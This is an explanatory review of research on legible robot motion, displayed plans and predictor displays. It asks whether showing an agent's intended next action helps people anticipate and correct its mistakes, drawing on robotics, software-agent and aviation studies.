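# Showing What an AI or Robot Will Do Next: Does It Help People Anticipate and Correct Its Behaviour?

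## What it means to show an agent's intentions

Robots and software agents can show people what they are about to do. A robot arm can move so that its target becomes obvious early, a delivery robot can project its path onto the pavement, and an agent built on a language model (a program that carries out long tasks, such as booking travel through a web browser) can write out a plan before it starts. Researchers study these techniques under several names, including legibility, transparency and intent communication. They hope the techniques will help people anticipate the machine's behaviour and stop or change more of it when it is wrong, but a technique can help people anticipate behaviour without helping them correct it.

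A robot arm might be clearing a table where two cups stand a few centimetres apart, one empty and the other half full of coffee that somebody still means to drink. The arm should take the empty one. When it starts to move, a person at the table needs to know which cup it is heading for while there is still time to call out or press a stop button. Knowing this is nearly useless if the person finds out only when the fingers close round the full cup, or finds out early but doesn't notice that it is the wrong cup.

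### Legible and predictable behaviour

Suppose two cups stand close together and a robot arm reaches straight for the empty one, on the right. Anyone who already knew the target would expect exactly that movement. But for much of the way, a straight reach for either cup looks the same. If the hand instead swung wide to the right, a watcher would guess the target almost at once, though someone who already knew it would find the detour odd.

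*Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2014) uses nearly this case, a hand reaching for one of two objects, to separate two properties. Each reach has only one of them. Legible behaviour, such as the wide reach, lets an observer infer the agent's goal quickly and confidently while the action is under way. Predictable behaviour, such as the straight reach, matches what an observer who already knows the goal would expect.

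The two properties depend on opposite inferences. Legibility depends on inferring a goal from an action, as when an observer sees someone pouring beans into a grinder and concludes that she wants coffee. Predictability depends on inferring the action from the goal, so an observer who already knows she wants coffee expects her to pour the beans. Dragan and Srinivasa also compare legible motion to the careful handwriting people use when others have to read it, and predictable motion to the scrawl a friend would expect to find in your diary. Predictable motion is also legible when there is only one cup on the table to reach for, but it need not be when there are two. Roboticists had often treated legibility as a by-product of predictability, but for this reason Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013), in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, called the properties "fundamentally different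 and often contradictory". They also defined both mathematically, in a form that a motion planner can optimise.

Both properties depend on the viewer as well as the movement. Whether a person finds a path predictable depends on what they believe about the machine. When Dragan and Srinivasa showed people videos of straight and curved reaches, viewers rated the straight one closer to their expectations if the mover was a dot on a screen or a human arm, but there was no such difference for HERB, a real two-armed robot. The researchers then asked five more people what path they would expect from HERB and got five different answers. One person thought the hand was so big that it would have to come in from the side to avoid knocking over the other object.

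A robot with a clear goal can still move unpredictably. In *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction*, Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues (2026) point out that it may jitter or replan abruptly on the way there. In another of their examples, an assistive arm is already holding a cup but gives no sign of whether it will hand it over or set it down, so a watcher knows which object the arm is handling but not what it will do next.

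Researchers use these terms less consistently than these definitions suggest. Chakraborti, Kulkarni and colleagues (2018), in *Explicability?*, surveyed work on robot planning and found that uses overlap and sometimes conflict. They call behaviour "explicable" if it matches an observer's expectations, and "predictable" only if the observer can foretell its remaining steps. Behaviour can be explicable without being predictable. For example, if a robot's hand could pass a vase equally well on either side, an observer would not be surprised by either route but could not easily foretell which one the hand would take. *Legible and Intuitive Multi-modal Robot State and Intent Communication* (2026) uses "legibility" to mean that people interpret a robot's messages correctly. OpenAI's *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* also applies the word to software, in a section on the "legibility of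 agent activity".

### Plans, explanations and traces

A software agent has no arm to watch, so it can show its intentions only in words or pictures. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) studies Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser. In one example, a person has it buy museum tickets. The user can edit the agent's plan before it starts and take over the browser at any point, and the user must approve the payment.

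Suppose a user asks an agent to buy two adult museum tickets for Saturday. A plan sets out the steps to come: open the museum's own site, choose Saturday, add two adult tickets, and pay. An explanation gives the reason for a step, for instance that the museum's own site is more reliable than a reseller's. A trace records the steps the agent has already taken: it opened the site, chose Sunday, and added two tickets. In this case, only the trace shows the mistake. If the plan had said Sunday, the user could have caught the error before the agent did anything. Although a trace only records past steps, a user who reads it before approving the payment can still avoid buying the wrong tickets.

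Interfaces tend to show all of this on one screen, and researchers tend to use one word for it. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues use "trace" for the planned steps, the actions taken, the motives for them and the screenshots together. The term fairly describes what users see, but when people with such a display catch more errors, or no more errors, nobody can tell whether the plan affected the result.

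Other authors make sharper distinctions. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) separates plan preview, which comes before consequential steps, from action explanation, which covers why the system considered a step appropriate. Research on human supervisors of military and other autonomous systems often uses a model from Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*. In the summary by Chen, Barnes and colleagues, level 1 covers the agent's current actions and plans, level 2 its reasoning, and level 3 its projection of future outcomes. Separating plans from projected outcomes is useful because a projection can reveal a problem with a plan. The plan "Buy tickets for Monday" may look fine until the user sees the projection "you will arrive to find the museum closed."

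A planned-action display is any explicit signal of what the agent will do next, such as a drawn path, a light, a spoken phrase or a written plan. Legible motion conveys this through the action itself, without a separate signal.

An agent's intention is the action or goal that the system is set to pursue, such as the cup that a robot arm's planner has fixed as its target, or a payment that will go through unless somebody stops it. A machine doesn't need a mind to have an intention in this sense. Engineers have long used the word this way. *Observable and Attention-Directing BDI Agents for Human-Autonomy Teaming* (2021), which concerns "belief-desire-intention" software, defines intentions as just the desires the agent is currently acting upon. Robotics researchers have used the word more loosely. *How to Communicate Robot Motion Intent* (Pascher, Schneegass and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 77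 papers, found that "robot motion intent" had no clear definition, and counted 172 separate things that robots communicated under that heading. Slightly more than half concerned upcoming motion, and the rest were attempts to get attention, reports of the robot's state, and instructions to the human.

A display can also show the wrong intention, or the agent can change its plan after displaying it. Display fidelity is how often the agent does what its display showed it would do. For now, the discussion below assumes perfect fidelity.

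### From anticipation to correction

In the table example, the robot's hand is now moving towards the full cup. To save the coffee, the observer has to work out which cup the hand is going for, realise that it is the full one, decide that it is worth interrupting the robot, and say "stop" before the fingers close. More generally, an observer has to anticipate the action, recognise it as wrong, decide to intervene, and intervene in time.

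Any one of these steps can fail even when the others succeed. A guest who has just sat down may see exactly where the robot's hand is going but not know which cup is full. Another may notice the coffee but assume that the robot has its reasons. A third may recognise the mistake but shout half a second too late.

A chain like this can fail often even when each link usually works. Suppose that each link succeeds 80% of the time, given that the one before it succeeded. Out of 100 wrong actions, the observer anticipates 80, recognises 64 as wrong, decides to stop 51 and stops 41 in time, so 59 errors get through. If a display made anticipation perfect, the number of corrected errors would rise from 41 to 51, a useful gain, but about half the errors would still get through. If the same display also made wrong actions look more reasonable, and recognition fell from 80% to 60%, the observer would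 correct only 38 errors, slightly fewer than without the display, despite anticipating every wrong action.

These figures are invented, but Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, measured a real chain of a similar kind. They had 36 people complete Python programming tasks with a coding agent that sometimes delivered code with a silent defect, meaning that the code was wrong and still passed the checks provided. In 71 such cases:

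- 65 times the participant did some checking beyond the compulsory checks;
- 40 times the checking addressed a risk that mattered for the task;
- 35 times it produced evidence that exposed the defect;
- 30 times the participant understood that evidence;
- 26 times the participant also fixed the defect.

The weakest step, from any checking to relevant checking, succeeded 62% of the time and every other step succeeded more than 85% of the time, yet only 37% of the defects made it through every step. Participants fixed two more by other routes, for a total of 28. The study concerns finished code, so it has no anticipation link and provides no direct evidence about announced plans. It does show that fairly high success rates at each step can combine into a low overall rate.

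An average rate may also overstate how well people notice the most serious errors. In *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026), 73 experienced users rated different kinds of agent failure, and the failures they considered most severe were also the ones they considered hardest to notice. The study did not test whether users would miss these failures, but if the ratings are roughly right, people are least likely to recognise the errors they would most want to correct.

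How much of the chain matters depends on who is watching. An observer is anyone who sees the agent act, whether or not they can intervene. A supervisor is an observer whose task is to accept, reject, stop or change what the agent does. Someone who meets a delivery robot in a corridor mostly needs to know which side it will pass on, so anticipating it well is nearly the whole benefit. A supervisor gains nothing by anticipating a wrong action and then letting it happen. In the review by Pascher and colleagues, 47 of the 77 papers addressed people in the supervising role, so the full chain is the stated purpose of much research on robot intent.

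### What the usual measures capture

Experimenters rarely measure the chain from end to end. They measure a part of it, or something next to it.

| Measure | What the experimenter records | Link |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction accuracy | Whether people correctly state the next action or goal before the agent carries it out | Anticipation |
| Time to a correct guess | How soon people name the right goal | Anticipation, and the time left for everything after it |
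| Confidence | How sure people feel about their guess or verdict | None directly |
| Trust | How far people say they would rely on the agent | None directly, though it may sway the decision to intervene |
| Correct rejections | How many plans that are in fact wrong a supervisor refuses | Recognition and decision together |
| Task outcome | Whether the job ended well | All four, mixed with the agent's own skill |

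To measure legibility, Dragan and Srinivasa told viewers to stop the video as soon as they knew the goal, and recorded both the time and the guess. Speed alone would reward wild guessing. To measure predictability, they told viewers the goal, had them imagine the path, and asked them to rate from 1 to 7 how well the actual path matched the one they had imagined. This rating measures how much the path surprised someone who already knew where it would end, so it is not a test of anticipation.

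Confidence is the measure that needs the most caution. Dissanayake and colleagues found that when participants missed a silent defect, they still rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of 43 cases. A display that makes people more confident may therefore have reassured them without improving their judgement.

Correct rejections are a much closer measure of what a supervisor is supposed to do, but someone who refuses every plan scores perfectly. The experimenter must therefore also count how many good plans people reject. Otherwise, a real ability to tell good plans from bad ones looks the same as a general tendency to refuse. The intervention rate, which Pagliarani and colleagues recommend alongside anticipation accuracy, also needs a second measure, because it could fall if the robot behaves better or if the person pays less attention.

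Task outcome is the broadest measure, but it explains the least about why performance changed. Chen, Barnes and colleagues report that operators consistently performed better as agents became more transparent. This supports transparency, but the gain could have come from any link in the chain, or from people doing their own share of the work better because they no longer had to figure out what the machine was doing.

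Researchers disagree about how best to help the observer. Some hold that a machine's movement should reveal its goal, because people already infer goals from movement and can do so without looking away at a screen. Others want the machine to display its plan, since movement doesn't reveal much of what matters, such as the date on a ticket. Sceptics argue that displaying a plan can weaken scrutiny, because when the plan looks reasonable, people can easily predict the next step but find it harder to recognise a wrong one.

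## The view that movement itself should reveal the goal

People guess where a hand is going well before it gets there. Dragan and colleagues based their argument on this habit. Psychologists explain it with a "principle of rational action", under which observers assume that whoever is moving is taking a fairly efficient path to a goal, and infer the goal from that path. Dragan and Srinivasa cite an experiment in which even six-and-a-half-month-old infants attributed goals to the movements of a humanoid robot as well as those of a person.

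If people read goals into a robot's movement whatever its designers do, they will do so even when the planner looks only for a collision-free path, and they may read the wrong goal. Designers should therefore make the planner account for how an observer will interpret the movement. As Dragan and colleagues put it, robots "must change the way they plan their motion".

Signalling through movement also means that the robot needs no projector or loudspeaker, and nobody has to learn what a blinking light means. Movement shows which object the arm is approaching, even when the software has misidentified it. If the software has mixed up two cups, a screen might read "taking the empty cup" while the hand heads for the full one, but somebody watching the hand could see which cup it was nearing. *Do Robots Need Body Language?* (2026) compares movement with lights, text and audio.

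### How an observer turns a path into a guess

To plan with an observer in mind, the planner must estimate what the observer believes at each moment. Dragan and Srinivasa derive this estimate from a score of how inefficient each path is. They assume that the observer expects efficient paths and finds a path exponentially less likely as its score rises.

Say the hand has travelled from its start S to a point Q, with several objects in reach. For each object, one can work out how much effort the hand would have wasted so far if that object were the goal. The waste is the cost of the path from S to Q, plus the cost of the best route from Q to the object, minus the cost of the best route to the object from S. If there is little waste, the object is a likely goal. In symbols:

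P(G | path so far) ∝ P(G) × exp(−[C(S→Q) + V_G(Q) − V_G(S)])

Here C is the cost of the path so far, V_G is the cost of the best route to goal G from a given point, and P(G) is how likely the observer thought G was before any movement. Strictly, the observer should consider every way the hand might finish its movement, but the formula uses only the best one. For the kind of cost that Dragan and Srinivasa use, this shortcut does not change the probabilities.

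Put the hand at (0, 0), the right-hand cup at (1, 3) and the left-hand cup at (−1, 3), and assume that the observer at first thinks both equally likely. For simplicity, let the cost be the length of the path. (Dragan and Srinivasa's own cost adds up the square of the speed along the way.)

A straight reach for the right-hand cup is 3.16 units long. Halfway there, at (0.5, 1.5), the hand has travelled 1.58 units and has 1.58 to go, so the waste is zero if the right-hand cup is the goal. The left-hand cup is 2.12 units away, so the waste is 1.58 + 2.12 − 3.16 = 0.54 if that cup is the goal. The weights are exp(0) = 1 and exp(−0.54) = 0.58, so the probability that the right-hand cup is the goal is 1/1.58, or 0.63.

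If the hand instead swings right through (1, 1.5), it has travelled 1.80 units by that point and is 1.50 units from the right-hand cup and 2.50 from the left-hand one. The waste is 0.14 for the right-hand cup and 1.14 for the left-hand cup, which gives weights of 0.87 and 0.32 and a probability of 0.73 for the right-hand cup. The whole path to the right-hand cup is 3.30 units, only 4.4% longer than the straight one.

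| Distance covered towards the cups | Probability of the right-hand cup, straight path | Probability of the right-hand cup, path that swings right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| 1.5 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| 2.25 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.88 | 0.88 |

The legibility score of a path is the average probability of the true goal along the way, with early moments counting for more. Dragan and Srinivasa suggest a weight that falls linearly from the start of the movement to its end. If the hand takes equal time over each quarter of the distance, the five rows of the table get weights of 1, 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 and 0, and the straight path scores 0.57 while the swinging one scores 0.61. The planner starts with the expected path and repeatedly makes small changes that raise the score. Animators have long exaggerated movements to make them clear. This planner's movements are exaggerated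 too, because that raises the score, although nobody programmed exaggeration into it.

The probability assigned to the right-hand cup reaches only 0.88 even when the hand has arrived, because it depends on how surprising the observer finds one unit of waste. *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion* (Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis, 2026) makes this dependence explicit by dividing the cost by λ, a number that represents inattention. When λ is 4, the halfway probabilities in the example fall from 0.63 and 0.73 to 0.53 and 0.56, so in this model somebody absorbed in their phone learns little about the goal from either path.

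### How far a path may stray

Without a limit, the planner exaggerates too much. In the example, a hand that swung out to (4, 1.5) before turning back would raise the halfway probability to 0.87, but its path would be 2.4 times as long as the straight one. The problem is worse under Dragan and Srinivasa's cost function, because the score can keep rising no matter how far the hand strays. Long before that, a real person would have stopped comparing the two cups and started to wonder whether the robot was broken.

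Dragan and Srinivasa (2013), in *Generating Legible Motion*, therefore limit how inefficient the path can be. They call the permitted range a "trust region" because the model of the observer can be trusted only inside it. The limit keeps the robot away from movements that make no sense to people, but the model still can't account for what people think when they see one. The researchers had to find the right limit by testing it on people, because the mathematics doesn't supply it.

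### The 2013 experiments

The first experiment tested whether the scores matched what people see. In it, 432 online participants watched slowed-down videos of a dot, HERB or a human making the straight and curved reaches described earlier. The researchers kept the timing, elbow position and finger movements the same in both HERB reaches, and cropped out the human's head so that participants couldn't follow the eyes.

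In the legibility half of the experiment, a correct answer scored higher the earlier the viewer stopped the video, and a wrong answer scored nothing, so random guessing would have averaged 2.5. Dragan and Srinivasa report that people who saw the legible reach averaged 6.75 and people who saw the straight one averaged 5.73. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.019) but small, with the type of reach explaining about 2% of the variation in scores. The benefit was weakest for the human figure. Viewers of the human's legible reach usually guessed right but waited longer to answer, perhaps because people have firm ideas about how a human arm moves and hesitate at even a slight oddity.

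A small effect is not very surprising here, because the two HERB reaches had nearly equal legibility scores (0.67 and 0.63) in the planner's own model.

The second experiment tested seven ceilings, ranging from one that allowed no exaggeration to one of 320. It produced 297 usable responses to 28-second videos of a dot. All the paths with a ceiling of 20 or more were significantly more legible than the straight path, and average legibility peaked at a ceiling of 40. This time the path explained about 20% of the variation.

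Legibility levelled off above a ceiling of 40, although the researchers had expected it to fall. On the most exaggerated path, people had either stopped the video very early or waited until the end, so the test revealed little about the middle of the movement. The researchers then showed another 90 people only the first half. These viewers guessed better and felt more confident with a ceiling of 40 than with no exaggeration or a ceiling of 320. At 320, they were also much more willing to believe that the dot was heading for neither object.

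This last result matters for correction as well as anticipation. The experiment suggests that too much exaggeration can make people think the robot has gone wrong. They may well stop it even though it is working properly.

### Working beside the robot

Watching a slow video of a robot is very different from working beside one. *Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration* (Dragan, Bauman and colleagues, 2015) had 18 people fill tea orders with a real two-armed robot. The robot reached for one of several coloured cups, and the participant had to fetch the ingredients of the matching colour, so recognising the cup earlier let them start earlier.

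Everyone worked with legible, predictable and functional motion. Functional motion reached the cup without hitting anything, along a path from a planner that searches partly at random. The main test was the third order of each round, when the robot chose between two cups that were further away and close together.

On that order, participants recognised the cup 33% sooner with legible motion than with predictable motion, and 17 of the 18 were faster. On the first order, where the cups stood well apart, legible motion made no difference. This is consistent with the model, which implies that a straight path is already legible if nothing else lies near it.

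Functional motion did much worse than both, but the researchers had generated a handful of functional paths and kept the one with the lowest legibility score, to see what happens when a path is accidentally misleading. The result is therefore a poor guide to how ordinary planners perform on average, but it does show that people read meaning into movement that has none. Participants thought that the robot was searching, or picking at random, or that it had "tricked" them.

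Participants lost much of the head start that legible motion gave them. Total task time was lower with legible motion than with predictable motion for 15 of the 18 participants, but the average difference was not significant (p = 0.27). In the video recordings, some people guessed the cup early, then hesitated and looked back at the robot to check that they were right, which may explain the lost time.

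Participants tended to rate the legible reach as closer to what they would have expected, despite its detour, and some even called it "direct". The researchers suspected that people were rationalising whatever had made their job easier. When they showed videos to 16 other people who had no ingredients to fetch, those people chose the straight reach as the expected one about 70% of the time. A movement may therefore seem more natural to people it helps than to people who only watch it.

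This is the group's best evidence that legible motion helps people act sooner, though it comes from 18 people and one ambiguous reach for each kind of motion. It doesn't show whether people would catch a mistake. Participants used the robot's choice of cup to work out which ingredients to fetch, so no cup could be the wrong one.

### What the observer can see

The original model assumes that the observer sees the whole movement accurately in three dimensions. Someone sitting beside the arm and looking along the table may barely notice a swing to the right. Nikolaidis, Dragan and Srinivasa (2016), in *Viewpoint-Based Legibility Optimization*, addressed this by computing the cost of the path as it appears in the observer's two-dimensional view. From the side, the further of two bottles appears higher, so the new planner raises the hand early when reaching for it.

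They dealt with obstructions in a similar way. Exaggeration achieves nothing while the arm is hidden, so the planner concentrates it where the observer can see the arm. Online tests with a moving dot supported both changes (p = 0.010 for obstructions and p = 0.040 for viewpoint). In the viewpoint test, however, scores dropped near the end, when the dot came back down towards its goal and several people thought it was changing its mind.

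With a simulated robot arm, taking the observer's viewpoint into account raised correct guesses from 20% to 44%, so most guesses were still wrong. If people were choosing between two bottles, as in the paper's other examples, both figures are below the 50% expected by chance, and the ordinary "legible" path must have misled them. Nikolaidis and colleagues accept that arm movement alone may not be enough from some angles, and they suggest moving the head and torso as well.

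People also often aren't facing robots that drive around. Taylor, Mamantov and Admoni (2022), in *Observer-Aware Legibility for Social Navigation*, studied a robot waiter that approached one of two tables. They dropped the extra weight on early moments, because an early signal is useless to a diner who is looking the other way. Instead, they weighted each point on the path by how near it was to the centre of the diner's field of view, and gave no weight to points outside that field. For the diner with the worst seat, the new paths kept the robot in view for about 44% of the time, up from 25%.

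Three hundred people then watched simulated approaches from five seats at one table and moved a slider to show where they thought the robot was going. With the tailored paths, people in seats with a poor view held the right answer for a longer stretch at the end. The benefit was smaller for people who could already see most of the room. A path tailored to one diner also tended to work less well for the others at the table, so a robot with several observers has to favour some of them over others.

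The tailored paths also had a drawback when the robot was coming to the viewers' own table: people in three of the five seats became uncertain again more often than with the original path. In the worst seat this happened 0.59 times per approach instead of 0.34, and in the seat next to it 0.81 times instead of 0.38. Taylor and colleagues attribute this to a sharp turn, after which the robot seemed about to drive past. According to the model, the robot's position favoured the correct table throughout, but people were paying attention to its heading. When asked how they had judged, 158 participants mentioned the direction of movement and only 63 the distance to the tables. Another 92 mentioned the robot's eyes or where it was looking, which the planner did not take into account.

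### When exaggeration makes things worse

In *Communicative Cues for Reach-to-Grasp Motions*, Kebüde, Eteke and colleagues (2018) studied how people make their own movements clear. They filmed 14 people reaching for one of two bottles, both without an audience and with an observer to whom they had to make their choice clear. Half did the observed reaches first. When people tried to communicate, they moved more slowly, taking about 750 milliseconds instead of 650, and opened their hand to its widest earlier in the reach. Many changed their grip, for example by taking the further bottle from above, but hardly anyone reached in a wide arc.

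The researchers then built every combination of these cues into a simulated arm and showed 30 people 96 videos each. They scored a correct guess as the fraction of the video that had played before it, and a wrong guess as 1, so lower scores are better.

| Cues in the robot's reach | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.533 |
| Wide swing only | 0.629 |
| Slower movement only | 0.504 |
| Changed grip only | 0.515 |
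| Slower movement and changed grip | 0.460 |
| All except the wide swing | 0.458 |
| All four, including early hand opening | 0.444 |

The wide swing that Dragan and Srinivasa's planner produces made people's guesses worse when it was the only cue. People did best with all four cues together, but the swing added little, since they did nearly as well with only the other three. Slower movement can score better even if people guess no sooner in seconds, because the score is a fraction of the video's length.

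Defenders of the original model can reasonably reply that Kebüde and colleagues didn't use its planner. They copied the movements of one of their 14 participants, always exaggerated sideways, and showed the result on a flat screen from across the table, where depth is hard to judge. They say that exaggeration may need to allow for the observer's viewpoint, as it did in earlier work by Nikolaidis and colleagues. The experiment still undermines the rule of thumb that swinging wide makes a goal clearer. A designer who adopts the swing without checking how it looks from the observer's position could easily do harm. A planner that controls only the path of the hand also can't produce the changed grip, which seems to be one of the better cues.

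### Costs that nobody knows, and robots that learn to move

The model depends on its cost function, which is supposed to describe what the observer expects. It is safe to assume that people expect a dot on a screen to move in a straight line, but as noted earlier, five people had five different expectations of how HERB would move. If the cost function is wrong, the planner exaggerates the motion relative to a path that nobody expected. A legible path may also pass closer to an obstacle than people expect, if that helps to distinguish the two goals, and an onlooker could think the robot is about to hit it.

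Dragan and Srinivasa suggest two solutions. The robot could infer the cost function from movements that the observer demonstrates, or the observer could get used to the robot. In their preliminary results on the second idea, practice helped when the robot's motion was already fairly natural, but the benefits were severely limited when it was not.

Recent work often trains the motion instead of optimising it by hand. In *Encoding Predictability and Legibility for Style-Conditioned Diffusion Policy*, Jacquet Crétides, Abrini and colleagues (2026) train a diffusion policy on 200 simulated demonstrations for each task and then freeze it. A diffusion policy is a learned controller that turns random noise, step by step, into a sequence of movements. They also train two small add-on networks, one on the most legible fifth of the demonstrations and the other on the most efficient fifth. Before the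 robot moves, a geometric test checks whether another possible goal lies inside an ellipse around the route. If one does, the legible network steers the motion. Otherwise, the efficient network does.

This answers a fair complaint about legible motion, that it wastes time and energy when the goal is already obvious. *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* (2025) aims for similar flexibility by making the degree of legibility adjustable. But Jacquet Crétides and colleagues evaluated their robots with formulas rather than human observers. Their stand-in for legibility measures how far the robot stays from the wrong goal, especially early on, so the score keeps improving as the robot strays further. People shown such extreme paths in a 2013 study began to doubt that the robot was going to either goal. Training on moderate examples probably keeps the robot away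 from such extremes, but only a test with people could confirm that its movements are easier to read.

### Which goals the observer considers

The formula compares a short list of possible goals, and the observer must have the same list in mind. With two cups, the list is obvious. With three in a row, the most legible reach for the middle cup is a straight one, because a swing to either side would suggest a neighbouring cup. On a crowded table, there may be no path that makes the goal clear.

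Sometimes the list contains the wrong kind of goal. When a robot and a pedestrian meet in a corridor, the robot's destination is usually obvious, and knowing it doesn't help them get past each other. Goyal and colleagues therefore replaced the destinations with passing on the left and passing on the right. In a study of 45 people who met a real robot head-on in a hallway, people walked more smoothly when its motion conveyed the passing side, particularly if it kept updating its choice. They also rated it as more competent and less demanding than a robot that conveyed its destination. In a second study, also with 45 people, legible motion still helped distracted pedestrians walk smoothly, although their ratings did not consistently show a benefit. The formula can evidently handle different kinds of goal, as long as the designer knows what people need to find out.

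A robot's goal is harder to recognise when the robot is making a mistake, because the formula includes P(G), what the observer believed beforehand, and most people will expect a robot to do its job. Suppose that someone at the table is 90% sure that the arm will take the empty cup, and it goes for the full one. With the distances from the worked example, the observer's probability for the full cup is only 0.16 halfway through a straight reach. The wider swing raises it to 0.23. So legible motion helps, but the observer still thinks that the robot is probably doing the right thing, and the more they trust it, the longer they will take to notice the mistake. None of the experiments described here tested this, since the robot never headed for something it shouldn't have.

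An observer can hardly fail to recognise a mistake in shared autonomy, where a person steers a robot while it tries to work out what they want and helps them get it. *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026) points out that such a robot can reveal only its guess about the user's goal, because it has no goal of its own. Its movement can show which object it has inferred, and the amount of control it takes over can show how confident it is. A user who wants the tea and sees the arm veer towards the coffee knows immediately that the guess is wrong, and is already at the controls to correct it.

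## The view that the plan should be displayed outright

Some researchers and designers want machines to display their plans outright, because movement can't always convey them. A robot arm can swing wide to hint at which cup it will take, but no swing could show that it will then rinse the cup, put it in the dishwasher and come back for the plates. A software agent that buys museum tickets has no physical movements for people to read.

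They point out that the robot has already chosen a cup and planned a path before its arm moves. With legible motion, the observer has to infer this choice, and some doubt remains even when the method works. Halfway through the wide swing in the earlier example, the probability that the robot was reaching for the right-hand cup was still only 0.73. A spot of light projected onto the cup would leave very little to infer. It would work just as well for the middle cup of three, where exaggerating the motion doesn't help, and the arm could still take the shortest path.

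A display can also show the plan before the robot moves and keep it on screen until a supervisor approves it. Legible motion informs people only once the arm is moving, when there is less time left to correct it. This difference should matter most when the robot is wrong, because an observer who trusts the robot is slow to notice a mistake in its movement, while anyone who reads "taking the full cup" will see the mistake at once.

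### Predictor displays

Engineers were building displays that predicted a vehicle's motion long before they had robots that chose their own actions. *A Fundamental Study of Predictive Display Systems* (Warner, 1969) traces the idea to a 1953 proposal by Ziebolz and Paynter. A computer takes the vehicle's present state, runs a model of the vehicle much faster than real time, and draws its predicted position some seconds ahead. It repeats the calculation as new measurements come in.

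In Warner's own experiment, people had to bring a simulated object to rest at a target as quickly as possible, using a control that could push it at full strength in either direction or not at all. The difficult part was deciding when to reverse the push. Say the object approaches at 10 metres per second and can brake at 2 metres per second squared. It needs 10² / (2 × 2) = 25 metres to stop, and an operator who brakes half a second late will overshoot by 5 metres. At 20 metres per second, it needs 100 metres. Few people can judge the stopping distance well by eye. But if the display draws the path that would follow from reversing now, the operator only has to wait until that path ends at the target before reversing.

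With such a display, people timed the reversal with consistent accuracy however Warner varied the task. With an ordinary display, their performance varied more and generally got worse the further ahead they had to predict. Warner concluded that predictive displays could be useful when people have a lot of information to process and would otherwise have to predict some way ahead in their heads.

He also distinguished four types of predictive display, according to what the computer assumes about future control:

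- on-line prediction assumes that the operator will keep the control exactly where it is;
- off-line prediction assumes some other course, for example that the operator will let go of the control after a short delay;
- exploratory prediction lets the operator try out an input on the model, look at the result, and apply the input to the real vehicle only when satisfied;
- supervisory prediction applies when an automatic controller is in charge, so the computer has to model the controller as well as the vehicle, and the person monitors and perhaps adjusts it.

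A software agent's editable plan derives from exploratory prediction, because the user can change the plan before it has any effect. A robot that projects its path for a supervisor does something close to supervisory prediction.

Predictors are especially useful when the operator's view of the machine is delayed. An untethered submersible must send its pictures to the surface by sound, which takes about a second from 5,000 feet down, and the channel carries data so slowly that a new picture arrives only every 8 seconds. By the time the operator's first response to a picture reaches the vehicle, the picture is at least 10 seconds old. In *Display Aids for Remote Control of Untethered Undersea Vehicles*, Verplank proposed drawing a square on the old picture to show where the commands sent since then would have taken the vehicle.

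In his simulation, the operator had to follow two straight ridges on the sea floor. Without the square, the operator could do this only at extremely slow speed, and a single ridge took about five minutes and 40 pictures. With the square, the operator completed both ridges in three minutes with 23 pictures. Verplank called these results preliminary. His simulated vehicle responded very simply and no current pushed it off course, so the square was very unlikely to be wrong. A real predictor's accuracy is limited by how well it models the vehicle and the water.

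Some aircraft displays show the predicted path together with the required one. *Design of Tunnel-in-the-Sky Display and Curved Trajectory*, by Funabiki, describes a display that draws a tunnel along the route to be flown and a symbol for the aircraft's predicted position relative to it. If the symbol drifts towards the tunnel wall, the pilot can correct the course before the aircraft leaves the tunnel. The pilot can therefore judge the prediction against the required route, but most displays of a robot's path don't provide an equivalent standard.

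### What pilots asked about their automation

Most of these predictors show people the consequences of their own commands. But in the 1980s, airliners began to do much more of the flying themselves, and crews had to work out what the automation would do. Wiener (1989), in *Human factors of advanced technology (glass cockpit) transport aircraft*, studied Boeing 757 crews at two American airlines over three years. The pilots were generally enthusiastic about the aircraft but had mixed feelings about how automation affected their workload, errors and ability to manage the flight.

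Woods and Sarter (1998), in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, extended a list of Wiener's into a set of questions and complaints that pilots raised when describing incidents. Pilots wanted to know what the automation was doing, why it had done it, and what it would do next. They also asked "How did I get into this mode?" and how to stop what the machine was doing. One complaint was "Unless you stare at it, changes can creep in."

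Woods and Sarter call the underlying problem an automation surprise. The crew believes the automation is set up to do one thing when it is set up to do another. For example, the pilots may expect the aircraft to begin its descent at a certain point, but it flies straight past. Surprises are most likely when the automation acts without an immediate command, the crew doesn't fully understand how it works, and the displays give weak feedback about what it is doing and will do.

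Crews generally discovered such misunderstandings when the aircraft did something odd, not from the displays, and this sometimes left too little time to recover. The cockpit showed the automation's current mode, but a small label that changes from one abbreviation to another is easy to miss. A pilot who notices the change still has to work out what the aircraft will do as a result.

Woods and Sarter wanted displays that draw attention to changes, show "what should happen next and when", and let pilots spot something abnormal at a glance. Their model was the moving map that airliners already had for horizontal navigation. A pilot who sees the route on the map bend towards the wrong airport can intervene before the aircraft turns. Woods and Sarter thought a comparable display of climbs and descents would be much harder to design, because it would have to combine three dimensions of space with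 time.

### Paths, lights and words

A robot can show its next move in many ways, and it often needs to convey other things. Pascher and colleagues sorted the 172 signals in their review into four kinds of intent.

| Kind of intent | What people learn | Example | Signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motion | What the robot will do | A robotic forklift projects its path onto the floor | 93 |
| Attention | That they should look at the robot or at something nearby | An assistive robot gently bumps into a deaf user | 13 |
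| State | What condition the robot is in, or what it has detected | A screen on the robot reads "stop" or "moving" | 39 |
| Instruction | What the robot needs them to do | A robot asks somebody to press the lift button | 27 |

Only motion intent directly concerns the robot's next action, but the other kinds can make that information more useful. A worker absorbed in another job won't see a projected path unless a sound makes them look up. Showing the robot's state can reveal a mistake before the robot acts on it. If the robot highlights the objects it has detected but not a glass on the table, an observer can guess that the arm may knock the glass over.

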